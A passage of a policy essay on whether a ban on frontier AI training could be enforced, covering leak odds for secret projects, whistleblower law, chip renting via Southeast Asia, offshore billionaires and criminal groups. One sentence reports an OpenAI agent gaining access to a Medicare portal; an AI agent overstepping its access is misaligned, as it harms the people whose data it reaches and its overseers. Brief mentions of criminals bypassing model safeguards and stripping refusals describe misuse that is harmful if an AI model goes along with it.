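The model treats 20 people over ten years the same as 200 people over one year, because only total person-years matter. The table shows the probability of a leak for several values of p.

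| Chance that one person talks in a year | 20 people, 1 year | 20 people, 5 years | 200 people, 1 year | 200 people, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The last two rows come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). To test conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing, Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI.

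Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to p. For PRISM he used six years and the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000, which gives a p of about four in a million. For the FBI he used six years and 500 forensic staff, which gives a p 60 times as high. He concluded that secrets involving more than 1,000 people quickly become untenable. But at his lowest p, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure, so almost any private AI project could count on its staff to keep quiet about breaking a ban.

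But Grimes chose staff numbers that made p as low as possible. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM. With 300 people, the same calculation gives a p of 0.04%. Grimes himself mentions that the FBI had 28 dedicated hair analysts. If no one else knew, p would be 0.44%.

Using only secrets that came out creates a bias in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden, so the estimate of p may be much too high. He also argues that the three cases are too different to support a general rule. Officials published articles about the Tuskegee study in medical journals, whereas Snowden had to plan meticulously and take enormous personal risks. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith,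 who objects that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They had come across the wrongdoing at work, so the number of people in a position to find out may matter more than the number taking part.

Grimes's original graphs also showed the probability that a secret had already come out falling as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula and noted that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. His formula also caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so even a secret shared by a million people would have a 37% chance of surviving the first year. This cap hardly matters for small groups with a low p, and the simpler formula above doesn't have it.

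The corporate cases allow a rough check on p. If 40 people at Volkswagen knew for nine years, a p of about 0.2% would give an even chance of a leak in that time. If 50 people at Theranos understood what was wrong, a p of 0.7% would give an even chance within two years. Both headcounts are guesses, and both secrets came out. Still, the first two rows of the table look more realistic for a company than Grimes's figures do.

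### What this means for a secret training run

A dozen engineers who spent three months training an open-weight model further would add up to three person-years. Their chance of a leak would be 3% if p were 1%, and 0.3% if p were 0.1%. For a team of 30, about the size of Arcee's, working for two years, the chance would be 45% at the higher value of p and 6% at the lower. For a project with 500 people who knew its purpose, it would be 99% or 39% within a single year. Leaks therefore protect much better against large projects than against small, quick ones.

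The count should include everyone who understands what the project is for, even after they leave. Shultz, for example, had already resigned from Theranos when he became one of Carreyrou's sources. The count should exclude a technician who looks after 16 chips in a rented room and believes they serve an ordinary business.

A clandestine AI developer needs to stay hidden for less time than Volkswagen did. Volkswagen had to deceive regulators again for every model year, and one failure would have ended the scheme. A developer can break a ban on training with a single run, then switch off the chips, delete the records and keep the model in a file that fits on a few disks. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's observation that many conspiracies only need to stay secret until they have achieved their purpose. If the purpose is to create a dangerous model, investigators who discover the project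 a year later may be able to punish the people responsible but not recover every copy.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Theranos carried on after Shultz's complaint. At the FBI, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal became public. A tip about a training run would need a response within days or weeks.

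On the other hand, p might be higher for forbidden AI work than for most corporate misconduct. Someone asked to help build a model that governments had banned as a threat to humanity might be much more willing to report it than a Volkswagen engineer who could tell himself that he was bending a pollution rule. A founder could try to recruit only people who rejected the ban, but this would be hard for a company that already employed thousands of people hired for other work.

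Members of a team also influence one another, so their decisions about whether to talk aren't fully independent. Several may talk after a respected engineer resigns in protest, but they may all stay silent if they share the same conviction or fear.

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and the company was late in reporting it. A delay in disclosing one incident is no evidence that OpenAI could conceal a whole training programme. But regulators who depend on a company's own reports can lose valuable time even when the company doesn't mean to hide anything permanently. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such deadlines help with companies that intend to comply, but a clandestine developer would ignore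 them.

### Protecting and paying people who report

Doubling p has the same effect as doubling the number of people who know. Governments can try to raise p through law, but the existing rules offer some protection and very little money.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. The biggest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who just ran the training might not qualify. The law applies only to developers whose models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. California's general whistleblower law would protect some of the employees SB 53 leaves out, because it covers any employee who reports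 a crime to the government, and breaking a frontier ban would presumably be a crime.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. Since August 2026, it has covered reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, also runs an online channel for anonymous reports.

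The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or violations of federal law involving AI. Someone fired for making a report could get their job back, with double the lost wages.

None of these three measures pays a reward. Someone who exposed a secret project might keep a legal right to their job, but the job would probably disappear with the project. By contrast, an American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers, usually 15–30%. Dyck and colleagues found that such incentives help explain why employees come forward, and that they did not lead to more frivolous lawsuits.

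To give a government a 90% chance of hearing about a 30-person project within two years, a reward would have to raise p to nearly 4% a year, about four times the highest figure in the table. Nobody has tested whether a large payment could do that among people who had chosen to join an illegal project.

The chip-smuggling bill before Congress would pay informants a share of the fines, which works well against a rich company but would work badly against a criminal group whose money the state can't find, or a start-up that has spent everything on chips. A fixed reward would avoid this problem. For example, a government could pay $5 million for information that led inspectors to an undeclared cluster above a certain size, and give immunity to junior staff who reported it before the training run was finished. Some people would send in false tips, but inspectors could check most addresses in half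 a day.

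## Could a company or a billionaire move the work to a permissive country?

A developer that moved to a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country or zone that does not adopt or enforce a frontier ban, would not have to disguise its cooling equipment or deceive local inspectors. It could train openly, or tell the host government and hide the project only from the states in the ban. An employee who wanted to expose the training run might find no local authority that would act on the report. The developer would still need chips, electricity, staff and a government that would not hand it over.

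### What the states in a ban would still control

Electricity would be easy to find, since all but the smallest countries could supply the 10 megawatts that 10,000 H100s need.

Chips would be much harder to get, because the few companies that can make them are in countries that would have to join for a ban to work. In a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI argues that once members stop supplying chips, the stock elsewhere will shrink as hardware wears out and becomes obsolete. But this would take years, and a developer may need its chips for only one run, so the number of chips already in non-member countries when the ban begins matters more than this later decline. MIRI wants every country with a very large stock to join, but a run of 10^25 FLOP takes only about 790 H100s for a year, and many countries with small stocks could have that many.

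Members would have only partial control over staff. MIRI warns that few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of emigrants could greatly strengthen a project abroad. A trained model is even easier to move than people. A company could copy its best model to a foreign subsidiary before the ban and continue post-training there with a small team.

Members could influence the host government through trade, investment and diplomatic pressure. How well this works depends on what the host stands to lose.

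### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Chinese AI companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips have already got around the restriction by renting them in data centres in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An American rule of October 2023 prohibited exports to third countries "for" a company with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover renting.

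Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres reveal who uses them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. That half could power about 700,000 H100s if all of it ran AI chips, but some of it serves online shops and social media. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

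These companies rented computing remotely for about three years without having to hide a building or move their engineers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the first serious attempt to stop this with its remote-access rule of November 2026. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also now maintains that many of these rentals had been illegal since 2023, contrary to what companies had understood from its earlier advice.

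The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because the agency had asked Congress for new powers over remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to grant those powers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), but the bill has not become law. National Law Review points out that the new rule doesn't cover chips rented inside the United States.

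It is too early to say whether the renting will stop. A Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, which cites the *New York Times*.

### Megaspeed

American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 over whether it diverted chips to China. Nobody has charged it with a crime, and it says its business is lawful.

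Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips. At $50,000 each, that would buy 40,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in a year.

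Megaspeed's company filings reveal little about who controls it. They name one owner, a Singapore company called Swiftdata, and both companies list the same two people as their only officers. In 2024, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. A lender with that kind of claim may have influence that ownership records don't show. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

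Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site. The US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List only 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. By then Nvidia's chief executive had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and members of Congress were demanding to know why the department had waited. The listing stops new purchases but doesn't remove the chips Megaspeed already has.

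The host governments were hesitant at first. Singapore has said it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it is investigating Megaspeed under its own laws. It also complained that American officials had given it little help. On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. Two weeks later, the day after the American announcement, his ministry said it would advise every data centre in the country not to host or serve the blacklisted companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

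Malaysia acted within a day of the public listing, so much of the delay was in Washington. If both countries joined a frontier ban, they could enforce their own laws without waiting for an American blacklist. But 17 months between an inspection and a listing would be far too long to stop a training run.

### Ships, crypto exchanges and special zones

For about a century, shipowners have chosen which country's safety, labour and tax rules apply to a vessel by registering it there, even if they have no other connection to that country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. Other governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports, where they can detain any unsafe vessel, regardless of its country of registration. These inspections work because ships have to call at ports, but an AI model can stay where its developer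 trained it.

In 2004, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands also each agreed to let the United States board suspect ships at sea under their flags, if it believed they might be carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. If Liberia does not answer a request within two hours, the United States may board. These countries earn money from lax rules, but they gave way on an issue that mattered greatly to a powerful partner, and doing so cost them little business. However, when Panama later removed tankers from its register for breaking oil sanctions, some moved to smaller registries or sailed under false flags.

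The cryptocurrency exchange Binance evaded regulators for longer by having no fixed home. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in 2017 and moved it to Japan within months, as China was closing such exchanges. Binance then announced a move to Malta, but the Maltese regulator said in 2020 that it had not authorised the company. For years Zhao maintained that Binance had no headquarters. The United States had leverage over the company because it had served American customers. In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao also pleaded guilty and served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Prosecutors would have much less leverage over a clandestine AI developer with no customers.

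Special zones offer companies a choice of rules inside an existing country. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets firms in regulated industries choose among the rules of several dozen countries or propose their own. A biotechnology company has used it to sell a gene therapy that American regulators have not approved. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera kept operating. The American company that runs it brought an arbitration claim against Honduras for almost $11 billion, about two-thirds of the country's annual budget.

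A developer in a zone like this could threaten a similar claim if its host country considered joining a ban. But although Próspera could choose its own regulations, Honduran criminal law always applied there, so the zone would offer no legal protection if Honduras made forbidden training a crime. A 10-megawatt data centre would also be conspicuous on an island that generates its own electricity.

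### Billionaires

A billionaire who owns a company outright has no outside shareholders to inform and can decide alone to move a project abroad. In many places the company would not have to publish accounts. A listed company would have to explain a large new foreign subsidiary to its board and auditors, and perhaps to investors.

Very rich people already use offshore secrecy far more than others. In a 2019 study, Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman matched leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panama Papers with Scandinavian tax records. They estimated that the richest 0.01% of households held about half of all hidden offshore wealth and evaded about a quarter of the tax they owed.

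The Panama Papers were 11.5 million documents that an anonymous source took from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. Journalists published their findings in 2016. The files covered more than 214,000 companies and other entities, with records going back to the 1970s. The Pandora Papers, leaked from 14 other firms, followed in 2021 and included more than 130 people on *Forbes* magazine's list of billionaires, about one in 20 of those then on it. Owning an offshore company is usually legal, so these figures don't show how many of these people were hiding anything improper.

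Leaks expose a lot at once, but investigators can't count on one during the few months a training run takes. Even a complete set of files may not name the owner. After the Panama leak, Mossack Fonseca itself could not identify the people behind more than 70% of its active companies in the British Virgin Islands.

Governments have had more success when they exchange information routinely. More than 100 countries now automatically share data on foreigners' bank accounts, and the EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. However, the main exchange system covers financial accounts and not data centers.

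Billionaires are also exposed in ways that their companies are not, because governments can freeze or track their houses, shares and aircraft. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a group of Western governments blocked more than $58 billion in assets belonging to sanctioned Russians within about a year. Some money was harder to reach. According to leaked files reported by the *Guardian* in 2023, Roman Abramovich's children became the main beneficiaries of trusts holding at least $4 billion for him about three weeks before the invasion.

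Citizenship and family also give governments leverage. An American has to obey American sanctions anywhere. Someone who gives up their citizenship can still lose the right to visit, and their children may live, study or work in a country that has joined the ban. Someone who thought the project was worth any sacrifice might accept this. For anyone else, paying a little-known company to do the work would be safer than moving abroad, although the payments might lead investigators to them.

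### Rules that follow people and companies abroad

MIRI's main legal answer to relocation is a "do-not-assist" duty. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere. An engineer who joined a project in a permissive country would therefore risk arrest in any member state. MIRI would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries, offer asylum to whistleblowers and pay former AI developers to do safer research. Those salaries would make the developers more expensive for a foreign project to hire.

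The United States has tried something similar with chip-making. Since October 2022, its citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they work there for a foreign company. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. But the Chinese equipment maker AMEC disclosed in 2025 that its founder, Gerald Yin, had since switched from American back to Chinese citizenship. The rule worked on companies with a lot to lose and people who wanted to keep their American citizenship, but someone committed to the work could change nationality.

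Courts have also punished individuals who only shared knowledge. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in 2019. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions and received a sentence of more than five years in prison, which a judge later shortened slightly. His talk was public, however, and prosecutors would find it harder to prove that someone had privately advised a secret laboratory.

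MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-member countries, so that companies there could not undercut firms that obey the ban. This would hurt a business that wanted to sell its model to American or Chinese customers, but not a project that kept its model for its own use.

### Would a small state refuse to host?

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. Malaysia's behaviour supports this. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), and the United States was its largest foreign investor. Malaysia gave way even though many of its customers were Chinese. Under MIRI's proposal, China would be on the same side as the United States, so Chinese companies' demand for forbidden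 training should mostly disappear.

A country with less to lose might decide differently. Suppose B is the yearly benefit of hosting a project, L is what the country would lose if members punished it, and p is the chance that they would find out and do so. Hosting pays if

B > p × L.

A 10-megawatt site might spend about $10 million a year on electricity, and rent and local wages might bring the host country's total gain to $20 million. If punishment would cost the country $200 million, a chance of punishment above 10% should deter it. If a billionaire also paid it $100 million a year, that chance would have to exceed 60%. A government that expected a share in a superintelligent AI might ignore trade losses.

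Members can try to change all three numbers. The remote-access rule already mentions import restrictions as a possible penalty for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. MIRI also proposes rewarding countries for joining by letting them use members' computing clusters for permitted work, giving them technical help and paying a share of their monitoring costs. It expects small countries to hesitate over those costs, which are large compared with their economies. A billionaire may offer more than a fixed reward, but the reward would be steadier than income from a project that could end after one training run.

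The Pacific island of Nauru, with about 10,000 people, licensed some 400 offshore banks in the 1990s, almost none of which had an office there. The Financial Action Task Force put Nauru on its blacklist in June 2000 and called for countermeasures in December 2001. Nauru eventually abolished the banks, and the task force lifted the countermeasures in October 2004. International pressure changed the policy of a very small state that was earning money from secrecy, but it took more than four years.

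## Would criminal groups train a frontier model?

In an online discussion of MIRI's proposed treaty, a MIRI researcher replied to a reader who asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building a superintelligent AI.

### The cartel argument

The reader pointed out that cartels already take an interest in unusual technology and weapons, have huge resources and are hard to defeat permanently. A ban would leave many chips with no lawful use, and a cartel could acquire them. If everyone else had stopped, a cartel would be strongly tempted by the prospect of a decisive advantage over governments. The reader also expected a surprising number of AI researchers to defect to cartels once their work was illegal. The reader saw no alternative except to recognise cartels as something like states and bring them into the agreement, which would be a lot to ask.

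The MIRI researcher agreed that the problem was not trivial but doubted that many chips would be spare. The draft treaty lets people keep running today's models on monitored hardware, so chips would still have lawful buyers. The researcher compared the rest of the problem to keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands. Governments would crack down on chip smuggling. Few people know how to do frontier research, and most of them would face strong social pressure not to join a cartel. Governments could also disrupt recruitment, as they do with terrorist groups.

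MIRI's answer on spare chips is convincing about price, but a cartel doesn't need cheap chips. HSBC admitted in 2012 that it had let at least $881 million in drug money through its accounts, much of it from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. That was turnover rather than profit, but it would have paid for at least two training projects of 10^25 FLOP, including experiments. The comparison with weapons is weaker, because anyone can download an open-weight model and build on it, which isn't possible with enriched uranium.

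The two sides disagree most about whether a criminal group would want to train a model and could get skilled people to do it.

### What criminals do with AI now

Criminals mostly use the same models as everyone else. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used its coding agent to break into at least 17 organisations, steal their data and draft ransom notes, some demanding more than $500,000. Another customer used Claude to develop ransomware, which they seemed unable to write unaided, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that scam centres in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria had used ChatGPT. It concluded that malicious users were speeding up familiar methods rather than gaining new offensive abilities.

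Some criminals steal access to models instead of paying for it. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network that had collected leaked access keys belonging to Microsoft customers and used them to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The network resold the access with instructions for getting around the safeguards.

Sellers on criminal forums advertise models of their own, but the claims tend to prove false when someone checks. Google's threat intelligence team reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a hacking tool advertised as a custom-built private AI, ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks had found that one tool sold under the name WormGPT used xAI's Grok and another used Mixtral, an open-weight model by Mistral.

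None of these reports describes a criminal group training a large model from scratch. The nearest cases involve small changes to open models. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has found offenders fine-tuning open image generators to produce child abuse images. Fine-tuning of this kind takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

AI companies mainly see what their own customers do, so they would probably miss a group that trained a model on its own hardware. The forum advertisements are better evidence. Sellers clearly think customers would pay for a purpose-built criminal model, but the sellers investigators examined had found it easier to rename someone else's model.

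Policy writing also assumes that criminals would use AI tools built by others. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, lists seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, all involving tools that someone else could have built. Chan also notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. A criminal who can rent such a model has little reason to spend millions training a worse one.

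### Radios and submarines

Cartels have built impressive technology when it helped them sell drugs. The Zetas, a Mexican cartel, ran a private radio network across much of the country, with solar-powered antennas on remote hills. In late 2011, the Mexican army said it had dismantled part of the network in four northern states and seized 167 antennas. Colombian traffickers have used home-made submarines since at least the 2000s. In July 2025, Colombia's navy seized an uncrewed one with a Starlink satellite antenna.

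Some of the specialists behind this work were forced to do it. The Mexican news site Animal Político reported in 2012 that at least 36 engineers and technicians had disappeared since 2008, and investigators suspected that cartels had forced some of them to work on communications. A cartel could try the same with AI researchers. But while a gang leader can test a radio by using it, only another expert can judge the hundreds of choices involved in training a model. An unwilling researcher could therefore waste months of computing without the captors noticing.

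Willing experts can also endanger their employers. Christian Rodriguez, a Colombian engineer, built an encrypted telephone system for Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the leader of the Sinaloa cartel. The FBI persuaded Rodriguez to cooperate in 2011, and he gave agents the encryption keys. The agents recorded the cartel's calls for months, and prosecutors played some of them at Guzmán's trial. Guzmán depended on Rodriguez for a system he did not understand, and a cartel that trained a model would depend on its engineers even more.

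The submarines and radios also used technology others had proved, and they began to pay for themselves within weeks, whereas a training run earns nothing until it ends and may fail.

### Prince Group's bitcoin mines

Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, is the best indication of how much computing a criminal organisation might run. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged its founder and chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, the group had dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries. Prosecutors allege that it held hundreds of trafficked workers in compounds and forced them to swindle people online.

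Prosecutors say that Prince Group laundered some of its stolen money by spending it on bitcoin mining. Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". One of the group's operations, LuBian, was for a time among the six largest bitcoin miners. The data company Arkham estimated that LuBian provided almost 6% of the bitcoin network's computing power in May 2020. The network then used roughly seven gigawatts, so LuBian's share would have been around 400 megawatts, enough to power about 400,000 H100s. Some of the machines may have belonged to outside miners who had joined LuBian's pool.

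Mining machines can't train an AI model, but the land, power contracts and maintenance crews would be useful for a data centre. If the allegations are true, a criminal organisation ran computing on this scale and passed it off as an ordinary business.

The American government also asked a court to let it keep 127,271 bitcoins linked to Chen, then worth about $15 billion. A training project on the scale of Grok 4 would cost $7–16 billion including experiments, so this sum would have covered all but the highest estimates. But Chen had probably lost the coins long before then. VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* reports that an almost identical number vanished from LuBian in a hack in December 2020, when they were worth $3.5 billion. Chen and his company sent about 1,500 messages over the blockchain, offering the hacker a reward for returning them.

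American officials have not explained how they got the coins. A Chinese state cybersecurity centre has accused the United States of carrying out the hack. In March 2026, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the government's claim, calling many of the allegations demonstrably false. Victims of the 11 September attacks have also claimed the coins, arguing that LuBian, which had a facility in Iran, was an arm of the Iranian state, according to Protos' *9/11 victims claim bitcoins seized from Chinese-Iranian mining pool*.

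Prince Group began around 2015, and prosecutors say bribes and political influence protected it for years. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* quotes an allegation that executives paid officials for warnings of police raids. The group collapsed quickly once governments moved against it. Cambodia stripped Chen of his citizenship in December 2025 and handed him to China in January, and its central bank put his Prince Bank into liquidation, according to VietTimes' *Chen Zhi bị đưa về Trung Quốc*. In May, a Hong Kong court froze more than $1.15 billion in assets tied to him, according to CNA's *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*.

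Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July 2026 on suspicion of fraud, running casinos, intentional injury and other crimes, according to Caixin's *押解回国半年后 跨境赌诈犯罪集团头目陈志被批捕* (2026). He has not been convicted. Zhang's *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (2026) explains that he could face the death penalty on the injury charge.

Cryptocurrency mining suited a group like this because it turned stolen money into new coins with no link to the victims. Training a secret model would not launder money, but renting out AI chips might, because it would bring in payments from real customers. A criminal group that moved from mining into cloud computing would own the hardware for a forbidden training run, although under a frontier ban it would have to declare the chips or hide them.

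### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, was not driven by profit. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world was about to end. Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and US Senate investigators put its assets at around $1 billion in 1995. The sect recruited science graduates, including the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and the biologist Seiichi Endo, and had them develop weapons to kill large numbers of people.

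Aum's biological programme failed. The sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. The material was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993, members released anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Residents complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, and scientists later found that the sect had used a vaccine strain. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts* calls the programme the most extensive ever discovered outside a government and finds that repeated failure did not discourage the sect.

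The chemical programme partly succeeded. Tsuchiya made the nerve agent sarin in a laboratory. Aum also built a plant to produce about 70 tonnes of it, but the plant never worked properly. Members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands.

The most thorough account of the cult's weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. When the study came out, Danzig explained the difference between the chemical and biological programmes by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a feel for the work that comes only from practice (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Similarly, repeating a published AI training run is closer to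 following a recipe, while going beyond it takes experienced people whom a cult or cartel would find hard to recruit.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes much of Aum's failure to fantastical thinking, ideological restrictions and Asahara's whims. Danzig and colleagues found that the sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund projects, but distorted the work and hid its problems from the leaders. A similar group training a model would have the advantage of being able to test it every day and see whether it was improving. Aum's biologists often did not know whether their product was dangerous until after an attack.

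### Why the police missed it

Japanese police had reasons to investigate Aum years before the subway attack. In November 1989, members murdered a lawyer who was preparing a case against the sect, along with his wife and baby son, and left an Aum badge in the flat. After the Matsumoto attack in June 1994, police suspected a local man for months; he had called an ambulance for his wife. Neighbours of Aum's compound complained of fumes that July, and by the end of the year police scientists had found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there.

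The police moved slowly for several reasons. Aum was a registered religious corporation that was quick to sue its critics, and officers feared accusations of religious persecution. Separate prefectural forces handled the murder, the gas attack and the fumes, so nobody put the evidence together early enough. Making sarin was not a crime in Japan until after the subway attack. The police planned to raid the compound on 22 March 1995, and Asahara ordered the subway attack partly to stop them.

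However, Danzig and colleagues found that even weak and badly aimed police pressure disrupted the weapons programmes. When a newspaper reported the soil samples on 1 January 1995, Aum destroyed most of its sarin and disguised the production plant as a place of worship. It then had to make the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry, and the result was impure, which probably saved many lives.

This is encouraging for a frontier ban, because a group that expects a search may shut down its own training run. But the group could copy the unfinished model and resume elsewhere, whereas Aum had to start again with new chemicals. The legal gap is easier to avoid, because a government that adopted a ban could criminalize preparations for forbidden training from the start, so that police would not have to wait for someone to use the model.

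### Would it be worth the money?

A criminal group that cares only about profit should train a model if

G × T > C,

where C is the cost of the project, T is the number of years the model stays useful, and G is the extra profit it brings each year compared with the best model the group could rent, steal or download. A project with a final run of 10^24 FLOP costs $14–33 million in computing. If the model stayed useful for two years, it would have to bring in an extra $7–17 million a year. But a model trained from scratch on that scale would be much weaker than Kimi K3, which is free to download, so G would be zero or less.

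For a criminal group, adapting an open model makes more commercial sense than training a frontier model. The group could remove the open model's refusals and train it on past frauds for a tiny fraction of the cost, probably without reaching the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Criminals who wanted a better hacking agent might exceed that limit. Criminal groups are therefore more likely to break a ban by improving someone else's model than by training a new one.

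A ban could also raise G over time. If it stopped public models from improving, banks and software companies would gradually learn to defend against them, so a more capable model would become more valuable. Its owner would have no lawful competitors and could rent it to other criminals, much as ransomware developers rent out their software. But any customer could inform on the owner, and victims would notice attacks that no permitted model could carry out.

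Falling costs would also help criminal groups. A project with a final training run of 10^26 FLOP now costs $1.4–3.3 billion in computing, which is too much for almost any of them. If the computation needed to reach the same capability fell sixfold a year, the cost would drop to about $40–90 million after two years. If a ban slowed the fall to twofold a year, the same drop would take just over five years.

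For an ideological group, G hardly matters. Aum kept spending after years of failure because Asahara wanted to bring about the catastrophe he had predicted, and no price comparison would have changed his mind. Still, a new Aum would probably find it easier to misuse an existing model than to train one, unless it wanted a superintelligent AI for its own sake. A few people in the AI field already argue that humanity should welcome being replaced by its machines. If some of them decided to break a ban, they would have the skills themselves and would not need to kidnap or hire experts, as criminal groups have done with engineers and chemists.

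Such a group would also be harder for the police to notice than Aum or a cartel. Aum committed murders, released fumes and angered its neighbours, and cartels attract investigators through drugs and violence. A dozen programmers with no criminal record and a room full of chips might commit no crime except the training itself.

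## What could stop a project once it is found?

A dozen programmers with a room full of chips may be hard to find, but once the police have the address, they need little more than a warrant and a van to take the chips away. Other projects would be harder to stop, because a company has lawyers, a billionaire may be abroad, and anyone can copy a trained model. The first case to consider is a project in a country that has joined the ban and wants to enforce it.

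### Orders and supplies

The mildest tool is an order to stop. A regulator needs a law that lets it issue one before a trial, because a lawsuit can last longer than a training run. In the case over xAI's turbines, after six months the judge had still not decided whether to order them switched off.

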